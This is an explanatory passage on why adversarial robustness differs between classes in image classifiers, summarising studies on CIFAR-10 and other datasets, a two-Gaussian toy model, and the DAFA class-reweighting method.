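Classes within one dataset share a resolution, network, training method and attack budget, so comparing them avoids many of the differences between datasets. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which have equal numbers of images. The table shows the two classes with the highest errors and the two with the lowest after ordinary training. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

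| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

After ordinary training, the attack succeeded on every image in these four classes. Adversarial training protected cars far better than cats. It also raised the error on clean images by 23.5 points for cats but only 4.3 for cars.

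*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) found similar differences on other datasets. The largest gap in robust accuracy between two classes was 6 percentage points on MNIST, 40 to 50 on several datasets of small photographs, and up to 80 on ImageNet.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, checked whether the same classes are difficult for different networks. For each network, they listed how far each class's accuracy was from the average, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the patterns are identical. On CIFAR-10, every pair of architectures scored above 0.93, and changing the optimisation method made little difference. They concluded that the pattern comes from the data. The evidence is weaker for MNIST, where two architectures scored only 0.64.

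A class might be difficult because its examples are widely scattered or because it is close to other classes. Xu and colleagues analysed the first possibility with two Gaussian classes of different spread. For example, if the means are at −3 and 3 on a line and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the most accurate boundary is at −0.78 and misclassifies 1.3% of the narrow class and about 3% of the wide one. The most robust boundary against an attacker with a budget of 1 is at −0.34, closer to the wide class. Without an attack, this boundary lowers the error of the narrow, easier class to 0.4% and raises that of the wide class to 4.7%. On CIFAR-10, however, the clean errors of the easy classes rose too, so the model explains the growing difference between classes but not the general loss of accuracy.

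In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) found stronger evidence for closeness. They trained one network adversarially on cats and four other kinds of animal, and another on cats and four kinds of vehicle. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes when grouped with the other animals and the highest when grouped with the vehicles. The cat images were the same in both cases, so their spread in the input space can't explain the reversal. Similarly, birds were easier to classify robustly when the other class was trucks than when it was deer.

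Across all ten classes, robust accuracy rose with the average distance to the other classes and showed no clear relation to variance within the class. But Lee and colleagues measured distance and variance in the internal representations of an adversarially trained network. A network that confuses cats with dogs probably represents them similarly, so these distances may partly reflect the errors they are supposed to explain. Variance is also only a rough substitute for density. The experiment with cats among animals and vehicles avoids the problem with distances, but it doesn't show how close the classes are in pixel space.

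How much robustness differs between classes also depends on training. Lee and colleagues gave difficult classes more weight and a larger training budget, taking both from the classes most similar to them. On the same CIFAR-10 images, this raised robust accuracy for the worst class from 21.3% to 30.5%, while average robust accuracy fell only from 49.8% to 49.1%.
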